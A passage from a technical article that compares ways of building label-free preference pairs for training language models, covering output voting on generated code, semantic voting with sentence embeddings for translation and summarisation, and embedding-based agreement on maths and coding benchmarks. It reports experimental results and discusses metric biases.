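Programs A and C agree on two inputs and differ on the third, because C fails only when every number is negative. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.6, the possible pairs are A over D and B over D, each with a margin of 2/3. C's score is too close to the others to form a pair with any of them. A, B and C would all have scored 1 if the developer had used only the first input, and C could then have become the chosen response despite its bug.

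A stricter rule would count two programs as equal only if all their outputs matched. A and B would then have two votes each and C and D one each, so C would rank no higher than D, although C works on most lists. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of rule brittle, since a disagreement on one unusual input can break up a majority. Voting on each input separately avoids the problem. If three programs each make a mistake on a different input, the two correct programs can outvote the wrong one on each of those inputs, so all the expected outputs are right even though every program has a mistake.

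Developers also have to decide how to treat programs that crash. If all crashes counted as the same output, they could win the vote on a difficult input, just as unreadable answers can in maths. Launer and colleagues exclude any program that crashes on even one input, which removes the problem but discards programs that work on the other inputs.

### The number of tests and their accuracy

Jiao and colleagues tested PFPO on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. They first fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's solutions to the training problems in APPS, a large set of coding problems, keeping only solutions that passed the dataset's own "gold" tests. The model had therefore already benefited from correct labels before preference training. They then built preference pairs for the same problems using different sets of tests. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

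| Training | Tests per training problem | APPS | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | – | 15.4 | 22.9 |
| Pairs from gold tests | 5.16 on average | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| Pairs from synthetic tests | 9.95 on average | 17.4 | 23.4 |
| Pairs from fewer synthetic tests | no more than the gold tests | 14.8 | 21.1 |

Synthetic tests did slightly better than gold tests when Jiao and colleagues used about twice as many of them. When they randomly cut the synthetic tests to the same number as the gold tests, training on the resulting pairs lowered the model's score. On LiveCodeBench it fell back to 21.1%, the score before any fine-tuning.

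The lead of synthetic tests over gold tests is less certain. The half-point difference on APPS is 25 of its 5,000 test problems, and the gold and synthetic pairs also used different values of ε and σ. These models also trained on unfinished programs, which Jiao and colleagues scored by completing each one several times and averaging the pass rates. With standard DPO on complete programs, synthetic tests again led, by 16.8% to 16.3% on APPS and 24.2% to 22.9% on LiveCodeBench.

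Generated tests can plausibly compete with gold ones, because gold tests often miss errors. When AlphaCode's developers examined 50 programs that had passed all the tests for an APPS problem, 60% were wrong. For their own dataset, CodeContests, they cut this rate from 62% to 4%, mainly by raising the average number of tests per problem from about 12 to 204. The number of tests matters because a bug may affect only some inputs. If a bug changes the output on one input in ten, five random inputs miss it 59% of the time and ten miss it 35% of the time.

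Only 62.68% of the synthetic tests made from the model's own programs had the right expected output, compared with 82.41% of those made from GPT-4o's programs. After one round, training with GPT-4o's tests gave 17.9% on APPS and 24.0% on LiveCodeBench, which is 0.5 and 0.6 points more than training with the model's own tests. After two more rounds with additional problems, both models scored 19.1% on APPS, and their LiveCodeBench scores were 24.6% and 24.3%. Some of this convergence is unsurprising, because both models used self-made tests in the later rounds.

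These results separate the effect of a metric's resolution (how finely it distinguishes between responses) from that of its accuracy (how often it is correct). Cutting the number of tests roughly in half reduced resolution and lowered the APPS score by 2.6 points. Using tests that were 20 points less accurate lowered the score by only 0.5 points in the first round.

PFPO's margin helps explain why wrong expected outputs did so little damage. Suppose each input has one right output. A correct program then fails every test with a wrong expected output, but it becomes the rejected response only if another program scores more than 0.6 higher. With ten tests, this requires at least seven wrong expected outputs. If 37% of expected outputs were wrong, independently, this would happen on about 4% of problems. With five tests, at least four would have to be wrong, which would happen on about 7% of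 problems. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so these figures are rough. The margin can't make up for an input missing from the tests, because two programs that differ only on that input get the same score.

### Full agreement and low agreement

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a score like PFPO's predicts correctness. Two Qwen3 models wrote programs and test inputs for LiveCodeBench, and hidden tests checked the programs.

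| Programs | Wrong, Qwen3-4B (%) | Wrong, Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the majority on every input | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Matched it on half of the inputs or fewer | 92.0 | 91.3 |

The rejected response in a pair is therefore very likely to be wrong, but the chosen one may be wrong too. Full agreement is still informative, since 55.8% of the programs in full agreement were correct, while the 4B model got only 26.0% of problems right with a single program.

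The difference affected training. When the researchers used the score directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, the 4B model's single-program accuracy rose only from 26.0% to 27.8%, and the percentage of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. They then stopped rewarding high scores, used only the lower-scoring half of each pool to make similar programs less likely, and limited how random the model's outputs could become. With these changes, the two figures rose to 36.7% and 46.3%. DPO can't ignore high scorers because it always raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but a developer can be stricter about which programs qualify as chosen responses.

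Launer and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a reward for matching the majority's outputs. Accuracy on unseen problems rose from 31.6% to 34.5%. But in a run on the whole benchmark, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. They used the benchmark's own test inputs, so poor generated inputs don't explain the decline. They attribute the decline to programs that agree on wrong solutions.

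When the problem statement includes public examples, checking programs against them is a safeguard that takes little extra work. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on LiveCodeBench, removing programs that failed these examples reduced the cases in which the largest group was mostly wrong from 151 to 78.

### Workflows compared by their graphs

A workflow is a plan that combines several calls to language models or tools. For example, one call might write a program, another test it and a third revise it. *RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to produce the same workflow when users phrase the same request differently. It represents each workflow as a graph whose nodes are calls and whose arrows show which calls depend on others. After normalisation, two workflows are equal if their graphs are identical.

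RobustFlow samples workflows for an instruction and several rewordings of it, pools them, and scores workflow w by

s(w) + λ v(w)/n,

where s(w) is how well the workflow performs when executed, v(w) is the number of workflows in the pool with the same graph, n is the size of the pool and λ is a constant. The vote share v(w)/n serves only to break ties between workflows that perform equally well. The method is not label-free, since s(w) comes from unit tests or known answers. The highest-scoring workflow becomes the chosen response for every phrasing.

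The next table gives results on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The consistency scores run from 0 to 1 and compare the workflow for an original instruction with those for its rewordings.

| Training | Problems solved (%) | Consistency of steps | Consistency of dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 83.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning, then pairs from execution score alone | 86.82 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
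| Fine-tuning, then pairs from execution score and matching graphs | 81.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Training on pairs selected by execution alone solved the most problems but left the workflows less consistent than they were after fine-tuning. Adding graph matches to the score made the workflows much more consistent but lowered the solve rate by 4.9 points. Using one chosen workflow for all phrasings also encourages consistency, so graph matching may not explain the whole gain.

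Graph matching is stricter than behavioural equivalence, because two different graphs can produce the same result. It suits developers who want predictable workflows, perhaps because people have to review them, but is a poor choice for those who only want the task done. Even when predictability is the goal, a matching graph may be wrong, because some of the rewordings add a requirement, such as a particular output format, that an unchanged workflow may not meet.

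A similar structural rule exists for ordinary programs. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) replaces variable and function names with placeholders, then groups programs whose syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, are identical. This doesn't require running the programs, and programs that differ only in those names end up in the same group. But the rule would separate A and B from the largest-number example, although both are correct.

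### Feedback on individual functions

PFPO scores a program as a whole. If one of a program's four functions is faulty and the program is rejected, training also makes the three sound functions less likely. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) label each function separately. A stronger model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each one, and the researchers keep only the tests that the reference passes. The model being trained then writes the function bodies. To label a function, the researchers insert it into the reference program and run its tests.

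These labels come from a known solution, not from agreement. The training method builds on Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs. Even so, the experiment shows that finer labels can improve results. With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, switching from whole-program labels to function labels raised the average score over three runs from 10.9% to 12.3% on LiveCodeBench and from 11.3% to 12.8% on the hard part of BigCodeBench. Results on the easier benchmarks barely changed.

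A repair test supports the labels. Among programs that failed overall, replacing the functions labeled as faulty with reference versions fixed 74.9%. Replacing the same number of randomly selected functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions labeled as correct fixed 1.2%.

Labels from a language model were a poor substitute for running the tests. GPT-5.4 mini read each function and its tests and predicted whether the function would pass. It agreed with execution on 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones. Training on its labels lowered the score on hard BigCodeBench problems by about a quarter, leaving it below the score from training on whole-program labels.

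The generated tests caught 92.6% of errors that the researchers deliberately introduced into reference functions, but weak inputs still caused some wrong labels. In one problem about matching pairs of shoes, the only test for a function used an empty list, and a wrong function passed it. Function tests can also reveal errors that whole-program tests miss. One scheduling program passed every test in the dataset even though one of its functions returned values that were too low on some inputs.

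Nechnech and colleagues did not try replacing the reference solution with a vote. A vote might work because all the sampled programs fill in the same set of functions, so a developer could compare their outputs function by function. The developer would still need a way to divide the problem into functions without a reference solution.

### What outputs do not show

A program may fail to run because it depends on a missing library, private data or special hardware, and such a failure is weak evidence about the code itself. *DualGauge* (2025), a benchmark for generated programs, separates failures caused by the environment or the test script from those caused by the program, and fixes the environment or script before running the program again. Without this step, a correct program could become the rejected response because of a missing package.

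Where running code is impractical, developers can use static checking, which looks for errors without running the program. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* that a reward from static checks improved three of the four models they trained and cut training time by up to half for some. But a static check examines each program separately, so it doesn't show whether two programs do the same thing.

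Some problems accept several correct outputs, such as any shortest route between two points. Comparing outputs directly then puts correct programs in different groups, just as comparing strings separates equal answers in maths. As in maths, the remedy is a checker that tests whether each output is valid, or a rule that converts outputs to a standard form.

Programs with identical outputs can still differ in quality, often in speed. In the final version of CodeContests, 4% of the accepted programs examined in the AlphaCode paper were wrong, but 46% were either wrong or too slow. A developer can measure running time during the same tests and include it in the comparison.

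Security is harder to measure this way. If one login program stores passwords in readable form and another stores them only in scrambled form, both can accept and refuse the same logins. A vote on outputs then treats them as equal, and the insecure one may become the chosen response. DualGauge therefore tests security and functionality together, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, treats security as a separate kind of task. For writing programs, the survey recommends using execution wherever reliable tests exist and considering preferences about other qualities only once the code works. For preference pairs, this would mean grouping programs by their outputs, then using a security check to select the chosen response from the largest group.

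## Embedding similarity in translation and summarisation

A translation has no final answer to extract and can't be run like a program. Embedding similarity can still show that two translations mean the same thing when they share few words. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) therefore uses it in a reward that treats paraphrases as equally valid. The reward depends on s, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a response and a reference text. It is 0 up to a minimum similarity τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it. With τ = 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.5.

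That reward needs a reference text for every prompt. Semantic voting, the method of Jiang and colleagues, compares sampled responses with one another instead.

### How semantic voting makes a pair

1. The model writes 64 responses to a prompt and puts each finished translation or summary in a box. Responses without a readable box are dropped.
2. SimCSE, a small sentence-embedding model, turns each boxed text into a vector.
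3. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups vectors that lie close together and leaves isolated ones out. Only the largest cluster stays in the pool.
4. The response with the highest mean cosine with the rest of the cluster becomes the chosen one, and the response with the lowest becomes the rejected one, for training with DPO.

Mean cosine has a simple geometric meaning. If every vector eᵢ has length 1, the cosine of two vectors is their dot product, and the cosines of response i with all the others add up to

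Σ eᵢ·eⱼ = eᵢ·S − 1, where S is the sum of all the vectors in the cluster.

When embeddings have unit length, every response's dot product with itself is 1, so leaving that term out of the average doesn't change the ranking. Ranking responses by their mean cosine similarity to the others is therefore the same as ranking them by closeness to the cluster's average direction, and the chosen response is the most typical one.

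Both members of the pair come from the largest cluster. Outliers would distort the averages, and Jiang and colleagues also found that comparisons between clusters gave little useful information about quality. A rejected response from outside the cluster would often be off topic or unfinished, so the pair would mainly teach the model to avoid such failures, whereas they wanted to train on differences in meaning. The drawback is that the rejected response broadly agrees with the chosen one and may be just as good.

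Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with the German phrase "Facepalm und im Boden versinken". The sampled responses include "Facepalm and sink into the ground", a near-copy with "to the ground", a version that begins with "Flop", one that is still half German, and the single word "Facepalm". Clustering can remove the last two, and the vote can then rank the "Flop" version below the others. But the German idiom is about embarrassment, and an English speaker would more naturally say they wanted the ground to swallow them up. If one response in 64 used that wording, it would probably score low or fall outside the cluster, because most of the others are literal. The score can't correct for this because it doesn't take the German text into account.

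### Results for six models

Jiang and colleagues tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models translated German, French, Russian and Spanish into English, and summarised news articles and medical texts. Each model trained on the test inputs, without reference outputs, before answering them.

The study compared semantic voting with two other ways of making DPO pairs. In self-judging, the model grades its own responses on a five-point scale, and the responses with the highest and lowest grades form the pair. In entropy minimisation, the chosen response is the one the model wrote with the least uncertainty, and the rejected response is the one it wrote with the most.

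The table shows selected results. BLEU compares each output with a reference translation, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary.

| Model and task | Measure | Before training | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, German | BLEU | 16.12 | 3.45 | 18.21 | 18.04 |
| Qwen-7B, German | BLEU | 16.42 | 18.34 | 7.32 | 20.19 |
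| Llama-3B, German | BLEU | 6.35 | 4.78 | 10.52 | 8.71 |
| Llama-8B, German | BLEU | 20.22 | 20.83 | 0 | 20.76 |
| Llama-3B, news | ROUGE-L | 7.23 | 0.18 | 20.69 | 9.18 |
| Qwen-7B, news | ROUGE-L | 16.44 | 7.49 | 17.65 | 20.69 |
| Llama-8B, news | ROUGE-L | 20.68 | 0.08 | 23.23 | 20.72 |

The main advantage of semantic voting is that it rarely lowers a model's scores. The full results contain 66 scores, two for each combination of model and task in which the untrained model gave valid answers. Semantic voting raised 64 of them and left one unchanged. It lowered only Llama-3B's ROUGE-L on medical summaries, from 27.77 to 27.67. Self-judging lowered 42 scores and entropy minimisation lowered 30, sometimes to almost zero.

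Semantic voting beat entropy minimisation on 45 of the 66 scores, but on only one of the 12 for Llama-3B. On that model's news summaries, entropy minimisation nearly tripled ROUGE-L, while semantic voting raised it by two points. A developer who can check results on a few labeled examples might therefore do better by trying both.

Semantic voting also took only 0.1% to 5% of the time that the other two methods needed to build the pairs, because a small embedding model scores the responses and the language model doesn't have to process them again. This saves time only on scoring, as the language model still has to generate 64 responses per prompt.

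Because the models had trained on the test inputs, Jiang and colleagues also tested two of them on older translation sets that the models had not seen. Qwen-1.5B's average BLEU rose from 18.60 to 20.91 and Llama-1B's from 7.31 to 8.19, although Llama-1B's score for French fell from 11.03 to 9.64. For translation out of English, they used a multilingual embedding model in place of SimCSE, and both models tested improved in all four languages. Qwen-7B's BLEU for English to German, for example, rose from 12.18 to 15.22.

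### Reversed pairs and missing steps

Some models improve under reinforcement learning even when the reward is wrong or random, so a gain after training doesn't prove that the labels were informative. Jiang and colleagues checked whether their labels were informative by swapping the chosen and rejected response in every pair. The reversed pairs always gave worse results than the originals and nearly always left the model worse than before training. The damage tended to be greatest where the original pairs had helped most.

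So the labels do track something that affects the test scores, but the experiment doesn't show that it is quality. If BLEU and the other measures gave higher scores to typical wording, training a model towards unusual wording would also lower its scores, even if the translations were equally good.

Two further experiments each left out one step. The first dropped the vote, taking the chosen response from the largest cluster and the rejected one from the smallest. Performance fell sharply, evidently because cluster membership alone was too coarse to rank the responses. The second dropped clustering and ran the vote over the whole pool. Qwen-1.5B did as well as before or slightly better, but Llama-1B did consistently worse. Llama-1B produces more off-topic responses, which can shift the average direction used as the reference in the vote.

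Jiang and colleagues recommend sampling at least 32 responses at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0 (temperature controls how random the sampling is). With 16 responses, results fluctuated from one temperature to another, and very high temperatures made the responses too incoherent to cluster.

### Fine scores make unstable rewards

DPO uses only the top and bottom of the ranking. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, uses all of it. It samples a group of responses to a prompt and computes an advantage for each:

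Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others become less probable. When Jiang and colleagues used the semantic voting score as the reward r, average translation results were competitive with those from two other label-free rewards but varied noticeably between runs. Results from EMPO, which rewards each response according to the size of its cluster, varied much less.

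They attribute the difference to the form of the reward. A continuous score ranks every response above or below every other, and many of these small preferences are wrong, whereas cluster size gives all members of a cluster the same reward. To test this, they grouped the voting scores into five levels, with the top fifth of scores in the highest, and the fluctuations shrank substantially. Votes on maths answers also leave many responses tied, which gives them a similar advantage.

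GRPO's division by the standard deviation may worsen the problem. If every score in a group lies between 0.95 and 0.97, the division stretches the differences to the same scale as those in a group that ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. Small differences between near-identical translations then influence training about as much as a clear difference between a good translation and a bad one.

### Changing the embedding model

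Jiang and colleagues repeated the translation experiments with other embedding models and with a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and returns one similarity score. The table gives BLEU averaged over the four source languages.

| Source of the similarity scores | Qwen-1.5B | Llama-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.12 | 3.60 |
| SimCSE | 18.44 | 5.13 |
| BGE-en | 18.11 | 4.76 |
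| BGE-m3 (multilingual) | 17.80 | 4.62 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 18.50 | 3.54 |
| Cross-encoder | 18.31 | 3.83 |

The choice of embedding model makes little difference for Qwen-1.5B, where all five options add between 2.7 and 3.4 points. For Llama-1B, it determines whether training improves the score. DeBERTa-v3, the best option for Qwen-1.5B, left Llama-1B slightly below its starting score, while SimCSE added 1.5 points. The suggested reason is that Llama-1B's responses are more scattered, so the location of their centre varies more between embedding models. The choice of clustering algorithm also matters more for Llama-1B. Replacing HDBSCAN with mean shift improved Qwen-1.5B's score slightly, to 19.04 BLEU, but cut Llama-1B's to 3.85.

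A BLEU score of 5 still means very poor translations, so the Llama-1B column mostly compares how bad the output is. It shows that when the model being trained is weak, a result with one embedding model may not hold for another. A small labeled test set would reveal this problem, which the embedding model's scores would not show.

The cross-encoder did no better than the embeddings and requires far more computation. It processes the responses in pairs, which can take 64², or 4,096, passes for one prompt, whereas an embedding model needs 64. Jiang and colleagues still consider the cross-encoder promising for long texts.

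### How much comes from avoiding failed outputs

Several of the largest gains seem to come more from fewer failures than from better writing. Models that never produced a valid summary scored 0, so a response without a readable answer evidently lowers the average. Some starting scores are also too low to reflect ability. Qwen-7B began with 18.81 ROUGE-L on medical summaries, well below the much smaller Llama-1B's 27.62. It tends to reason at such length that Jiang and colleagues raised its output limit from 512 to 800 tokens (word fragments) so that fewer responses would be cut off before the answer.

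After semantic voting, Qwen-7B scored 29.63 on those summaries, a gain of 11 points that could have occurred without any improvement in content. If every valid summary scored 30 and every invalid one 0, the model would have made the same gain by raising its share of valid summaries from 63% to 99%. Real summaries vary more than this.

Llama-8B's starting scores were already high, and semantic voting raised its BLEU by an average of 0.5 points over the four languages and its ROUGE-L on news by 0.04. Qwen-1.5B's BLEU rose by an average of 3.3 points, including a 6.7-point gain in French, where its starting score was unusually low at 13.63. These results are consistent with the method helping most where many outputs fail, though a strong model may also simply have less room to improve.

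Jiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the pairs so that responses in the wrong format were the rejected ones, which trains the model to follow the format.

| Pairs | Qwen-1.5B, average BLEU | Llama-1B, average BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 15.12 | 3.60 |
| Semantic voting | 18.44 | 5.13 |
| Wrong format as rejected response | 15.73 | 6.90 |

For Llama-1B, format training more than doubled the gain, so format was probably its main weakness. Qwen-1.5B gained only 0.6 points from format training, compared with 3.3 from semantic voting, so correcting the format can't account for most of its improvement. Some of the rest may still come from fewer invalid outputs, because a response can have the right format and still be off topic or half translated. Reporting the share of valid outputs, and a separate score for those outputs alone, would show how much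 of a gain comes from producing more valid outputs and how much from producing better ones.

### Whether the tests favour typical wording

Researchers can check embedding agreement against known answers on maths and code benchmarks such as MATH500 and HumanEval. Translation and summarisation have only approximate measures of quality, and these may, like embedding agreement, give higher scores to typical responses.

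There is good reason to suspect this of BLEU. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) points out that word-overlap measures can penalise less common translations that are fluent and adequate. It focuses mainly on translationese, language that carries traces of the source text. If the reference translations contain it, a system that writes the same way scores higher than one that writes more naturally. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) describes how such references raise BLEU mainly through matches of common, unspecific word sequences, which a response at the centre of a pool is likely to contain.

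Learned measures can disagree with BLEU. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training with BLEURT, a learned measure of how close a text is to a reference, lowered BLEU on all three major datasets. Where the two measures disagreed strongly, most of the translations the researchers inspected had improved. A rise in both a learned measure and a word-overlap measure such as BLEU or ROUGE-L is therefore better evidence of improvement than a rise in one. On Llama-8B's medical summaries, entropy minimisation raised ROUGE-L from 29.48 to 33.86 but lowered BLEURT from 53.68 to 51.62, while semantic voting raised both. In translation, semantic voting also improved nearly every score from MetricX-24, a learned measure that estimates quality without a reference.

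Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that learned measures overestimated the quality of translations selected by agreement, compared with human ratings, even when a different learned measure had made the selection. Selecting with several measures at once reduced the problem, according to the human ratings. The finding may not fully apply to SimCSE, which is not a measure of translation quality, but it is a reason to treat the MetricX gains as an upper estimate until people have rated the outputs.

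Jiang and colleagues also used Kendall's tau to measure how well the voting scores ranked responses, with MetricX as the standard. Tau is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.21 for Qwen-7B and from 0.18 to 0.24 for Llama-8B, depending on the language. If there are no ties, two rankings agree on the order of a fraction (1 + tau)/2 of response pairs, so even the highest value, 0.24, means agreement on 62% of pairs. The method takes its pairs from the two ends of the ranking, where the order is more likely to be right, but many pairs are probably still in the wrong order.

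The trained model's outputs reflect the preference for typical responses. In Qwen-7B's responses, the spread of the embedding vectors fell by 13% to 21% in translation and by 11% and 16% on the two summarisation tasks, while the variety of words barely changed. Jiang and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because developers rarely train a model on its own outputs for several rounds and can raise the temperature if they want more variety. The first reason is weak, since ScPO used two rounds and PFPO three, and a developer who repeated semantic voting would start each new round from a less varied pool of responses.

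### Agreement rewards in 2026

*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which applies the same principle with a different metric. Each sampled response was rewarded for its average BLEURT similarity to the others in its group, the score used in minimum Bayes risk decoding. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B to translate English into Japanese, Chinese and German on test sets from 2021 to 2023, then tested them on the 2024 set, so the models were not trained on the test inputs. They also included a random reward as a control, which Jiang and colleagues did not do with their pairs.

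They scored the translations with COMET, which was not used in training. The average score rose from 0.616 to 0.719 with the agreement reward and to 0.638 with the random one, so a reward that carried no information produced about a fifth of the gain. A variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation or by the length of the response reached 0.748. This fits the suspicion that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies meaningless differences, although no longer dividing by length could also have helped.

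On one-sentence news summaries, the agreement reward raised Llama's ROUGE score from 0.362 to 0.410, while the random reward lowered it to 0.329. Mistral gained much less, from 0.231 to 0.247, and the two smallest Qwen2 models that Ichihara and colleagues tried got worse. As with semantic voting, outputs became less varied during training, with a larger drop in translation than in summarisation. The agreement reward also did not correct some misreadings. For example, one trained model translated "3 minutes to go..." into Japanese as if something would take three minutes to finish.

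The self-judging comparison depended heavily on the grading prompt. With the best prompt, self-judging scored 0.714, almost level with the agreement reward, but with a different prompt it scored below 0.5. The poor self-judging results in the semantic voting experiments may therefore be partly due to the prompt.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *SERPO* that voting on open-ended tasks can reward omissions that most responses share and reject valid alternatives. For example, two long responses to a medical question may recommend the same treatment while only one mentions when it is dangerous. If most responses in the pool leave out the warning, one that includes it is unusual, and a mean-cosine ranking could make it the rejected response.

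Wang and colleagues replace agreement between responses with separate criteria for each prompt, such as whether a response covers a particular risk. A frozen copy of the model writes the criteria, and another estimates the probability that each response meets each one. The method keeps criteria that distinguish stronger responses from weaker ones and revises them as the model improves. It raised scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, by up to 20.6 points over the starting model. Wang and colleagues did not test an embedding metric, so we can't tell from this result how often one would reject the safer advice. However, under their criteria a response can earn credit for a warning that all the others omit.

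## Embedding agreement checked against known answers

Ontalvilla and colleagues measured how often embedding similarity picks out a correct response to maths and coding problems, using a method they call Embedding-Based Agreement (EBA). They did not train any model, so their results indicate how accurately embedding similarity would label a preference pair, but not what a model would learn from it.

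### How EBA selects a response

1. A language model writes a pool of responses to a prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each response into a vector.
3. A clustering algorithm starts with every response in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, which produces a tree. EBA cuts the tree where the silhouette score is highest.
4. EBA takes the largest cluster and returns the response nearest its centre.

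The silhouette score measures how well the clusters are separated. For each response, a is its mean distance from the rest of its own cluster and b is its mean distance from the nearest other cluster, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. The score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over the pool. If a is 0.02 and b is 0.08, a response scores 0.75. The score needs at least two clusters, so the procedure divides the pool even when every response agrees.

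Ontalvilla and colleagues sampled 512 responses per prompt, drew pools of 4 to 256 from them, and averaged the results over 50 draws. Their main embedding model was Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

### Full responses and extracted answers

The central experiment used MATH500, the 500-problem subset of MATH. It compared an exact-match vote with two versions of EBA, one that embedded only the extracted final answer and one that embedded the full response, including the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with pools of 256 responses for the Llama models and 128 for the Qwen models.

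| Model | Single response | EBA, full response | EBA, answer only | Exact-match vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.77 | 63.85 | 69.20 | 71.90 |
| Llama 70B | 70.04 | 78.83 | 81.50 | 81.72 |
| Qwen 8B | 84.46 | 89.70 | 90.64 | 91.16 |
| Qwen 32B | 86.57 | 91.55 | 92.99 | 93.16 |

Embedding the answers kept 86% to 98% of exact voting's improvement over a single response, while embedding the full responses kept 58% to 78%. Ontalvilla and colleagues attribute the difference to wording and the structure of the reasoning, which can separate the embeddings of two responses that end in the same answer.

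*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports a check that supports this explanation. A judge model compared pairs of solutions to competition problems and found the same mathematical approach in 77.2% of the pairs with high cosine similarity and different approaches in 90.6% of the pairs with low similarity. Embeddings of full solutions therefore carry information about the reasoning, but responses that share an approach can still give different answers, as in the pens example.

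In pools of only four responses, answer embeddings beat exact voting by 60.06% to 58.22% for Llama 8B and by 87.73% to 86.38% for Qwen 8B. Votes among four responses often tie, and embeddings may break some of these ties by matching answers written in different notation. With 16 responses, exact voting was ahead for both models.

The embedding model also affected the results. With Google's Gemma embeddings and 256 full responses, accuracy was 65.14% for Llama 8B and 88.43% for Qwen 8B. The language model's own internal vector for the last token, which requires no separate embedding model, gave 62.06% and 86.23%. All four figures are above the single-response baseline, but Qwen 8B gained only 1.8 points with its own vectors, compared with 5.4 with the main embedding model.

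### Code and summaries

For HumanEval, Ontalvilla and colleagues embedded only the extracted code. With 256 responses, EBA raised accuracy from 65.98% to 70.06% for Llama 8B and from 83.45% to 88.11% for Qwen 8B, a gain of about seven or eight of the 164 problems for each model. More samples did not always help: Llama 70B's accuracy rose from 79.89% to 82.06% with 64 responses, but only to 80.61% with 256.

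The study did not compare EBA with grouping programs by their outputs. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on LiveCodeBench, embedding similarity did worse than CodeT, which runs the programs. One reason may be that a bug can change very little of a program's text. Kapoor and Khan (2026), in *ExecRetrieval*, paired 939 descriptions of Python functions with a correct program and, in nearly every case, four copies, each with one small bug. They then ranked the programs by how similar their embeddings were to the description's. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, at least one buggy copy scored above the correct program for 78.4% of descriptions. Ranking the five programs at random would give 80%, so the embeddings were almost no help in telling the correct program from the buggy copies. Without the buggy copies, the same model ranked the correct program first 97.6% of the time, ahead of thousands of programs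 for other tasks.

That test compares code with a description, whereas EBA compares programs with one another. But if a one-character bug barely changes a program's vector, the buggy program will probably be clustered with the correct ones, and EBA could return a buggy program or a correct one.

The gains on news summaries were small. ROUGE-1, which measures single-word overlap with a reference summary, rose by 0.8 points for both Llama models and 0.4 for Qwen 8B, and did not rise for Qwen 32B. Even the 0.8-point gains are weak evidence of better summaries, since ROUGE may itself give higher scores to typical wording.

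### The centre and the edge of the pool

Ontalvilla and colleagues also tried skipping the clustering and choosing either the response nearest the centre of the whole pool or the one farthest from it. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems on which each choice was correct. A single random response was correct on 52.77% of problems for Llama 8B and 84.46% for Qwen 8B.

| Responses in pool | Llama 8B, nearest | Llama 8B, farthest | Qwen 8B, nearest | Qwen 8B, farthest |
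|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.05 | 42.78 | 86.21 | 81.22 |
| 64 | 63.62 | 35.71 | 86.55 | 77.80 |
| 256 | 63.87 | 29.98 | 85.31 | 74.73 |

The paper's claim that the nearest response performs almost as well as EBA is true only for Llama 8B, where the two were level at 256 responses (63.87% and 63.85%). For Qwen 8B, EBA reached 89.85%, 5.4 points above a random response, while the nearest response was only 0.9 points above random. The farthest response did worse than a random one, by 22.8 points for Llama 8B and 9.7 for Qwen 8B.

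These figures suggest how well the farthest responses in a pool would work as rejected responses, but this is an inference because the study made no pairs. For Llama 8B, pairing the nearest of 256 responses with the farthest would give an accuracy gap of 34 points, or 17 points with a pool of eight. Prasad and colleagues got a gap close to 17 points from unfiltered votes on MATH with a much weaker model, but they could more than triple it by raising the agreement threshold.

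Pairs from Qwen 8B would be much less useful. The farthest of 256 responses is still correct about 75% of the time, so at most about a quarter of the pairs could rank a correct response above a wrong one. At least 60% would contain two correct responses, because the accuracies of the two responses, 85.31% and 74.73%, add up to 160%. Those pairs could only teach the model to prefer a typical solution to an unusual one. A model's outliers are more likely to be correct on problems it is good at.

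The figures don't apply directly to semantic voting, because it removes outliers before it chooses the rejected response. It's unclear why responses at the edge are so often wrong. If many are cut off or rambling, a simple filter for failed outputs might find the wrong ones just as well.

### Why embeddings crowd together

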